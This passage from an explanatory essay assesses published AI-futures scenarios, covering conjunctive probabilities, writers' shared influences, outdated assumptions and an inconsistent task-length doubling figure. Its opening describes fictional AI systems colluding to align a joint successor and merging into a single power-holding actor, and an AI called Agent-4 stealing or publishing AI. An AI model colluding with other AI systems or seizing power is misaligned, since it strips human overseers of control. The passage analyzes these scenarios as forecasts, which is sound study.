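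This transition requires the systems to solve alignment for their joint successor. In Loss of control, they do so in six weeks, after human researchers have struggled with alignment for years. If they couldn't, each would risk handing its power to a successor that served neither, and they might prefer to remain rivals.

One actor can become many again if someone steals or publishes its AI, as the Chinese hackers and Agent-4 do in Veld's story. This gets harder once the leader can stop others from using what they steal. If a many-actor world has a 3% chance each year of permanently becoming a one-actor world, the chance that it has done so is 46% after 20 years (1 − 0.97^20) and 78% after 50. A many-actor world lasts only if something keeps lowering the yearly chance, such as strong defences or the inspections in Plan A.

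### What scenarios can't show

A detailed story is improbable even if every step in it is plausible. If a scenario depends on ten events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. Its ending may be much more likely, because other sequences can lead to it. For instance, a dictatorship could arise without a committee voting 6–4. The AI Futures Project has also published a story by Alex Kastner in which an AI company's chief executive quietly takes over.

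Writers also choose the turning points, sometimes for practical reasons. Veld thinks the deal between the AI systems could plausibly collapse into a world war, but followed the branch where the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model. GO-Science leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios. This makes the scenarios useful for planning but biased as forecasts, since governments would probably respond to recession-level unemployment.

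Agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers know each other's work. Veld took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland advised CFG, one of CFG's writers commented on Veld's draft, and two of CFG's advisers also helped GO-Science. Three scenarios in which AI systems merge into one are therefore closer to a single finding than to three independent ones.

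Some assumptions in CFG's scenarios, which it stopped updating in April 2025, are already out of date. In Plateau, progress has slowed markedly by late 2026, whereas METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. In Big AI, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, but Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind in December 2026. Take-off, in which AI has made overall progress 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, was closer on speed. These developments make the faster scenarios more relevant but don't show which of their endings is more likely.

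Even GO-Science's newer set contains inconsistent figures. It states that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, but also that the length for software tasks rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase that implies a doubling about every three months. At a seven-month doubling time, the February 2026 figure would have been about 40 minutes. When the UK's health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.
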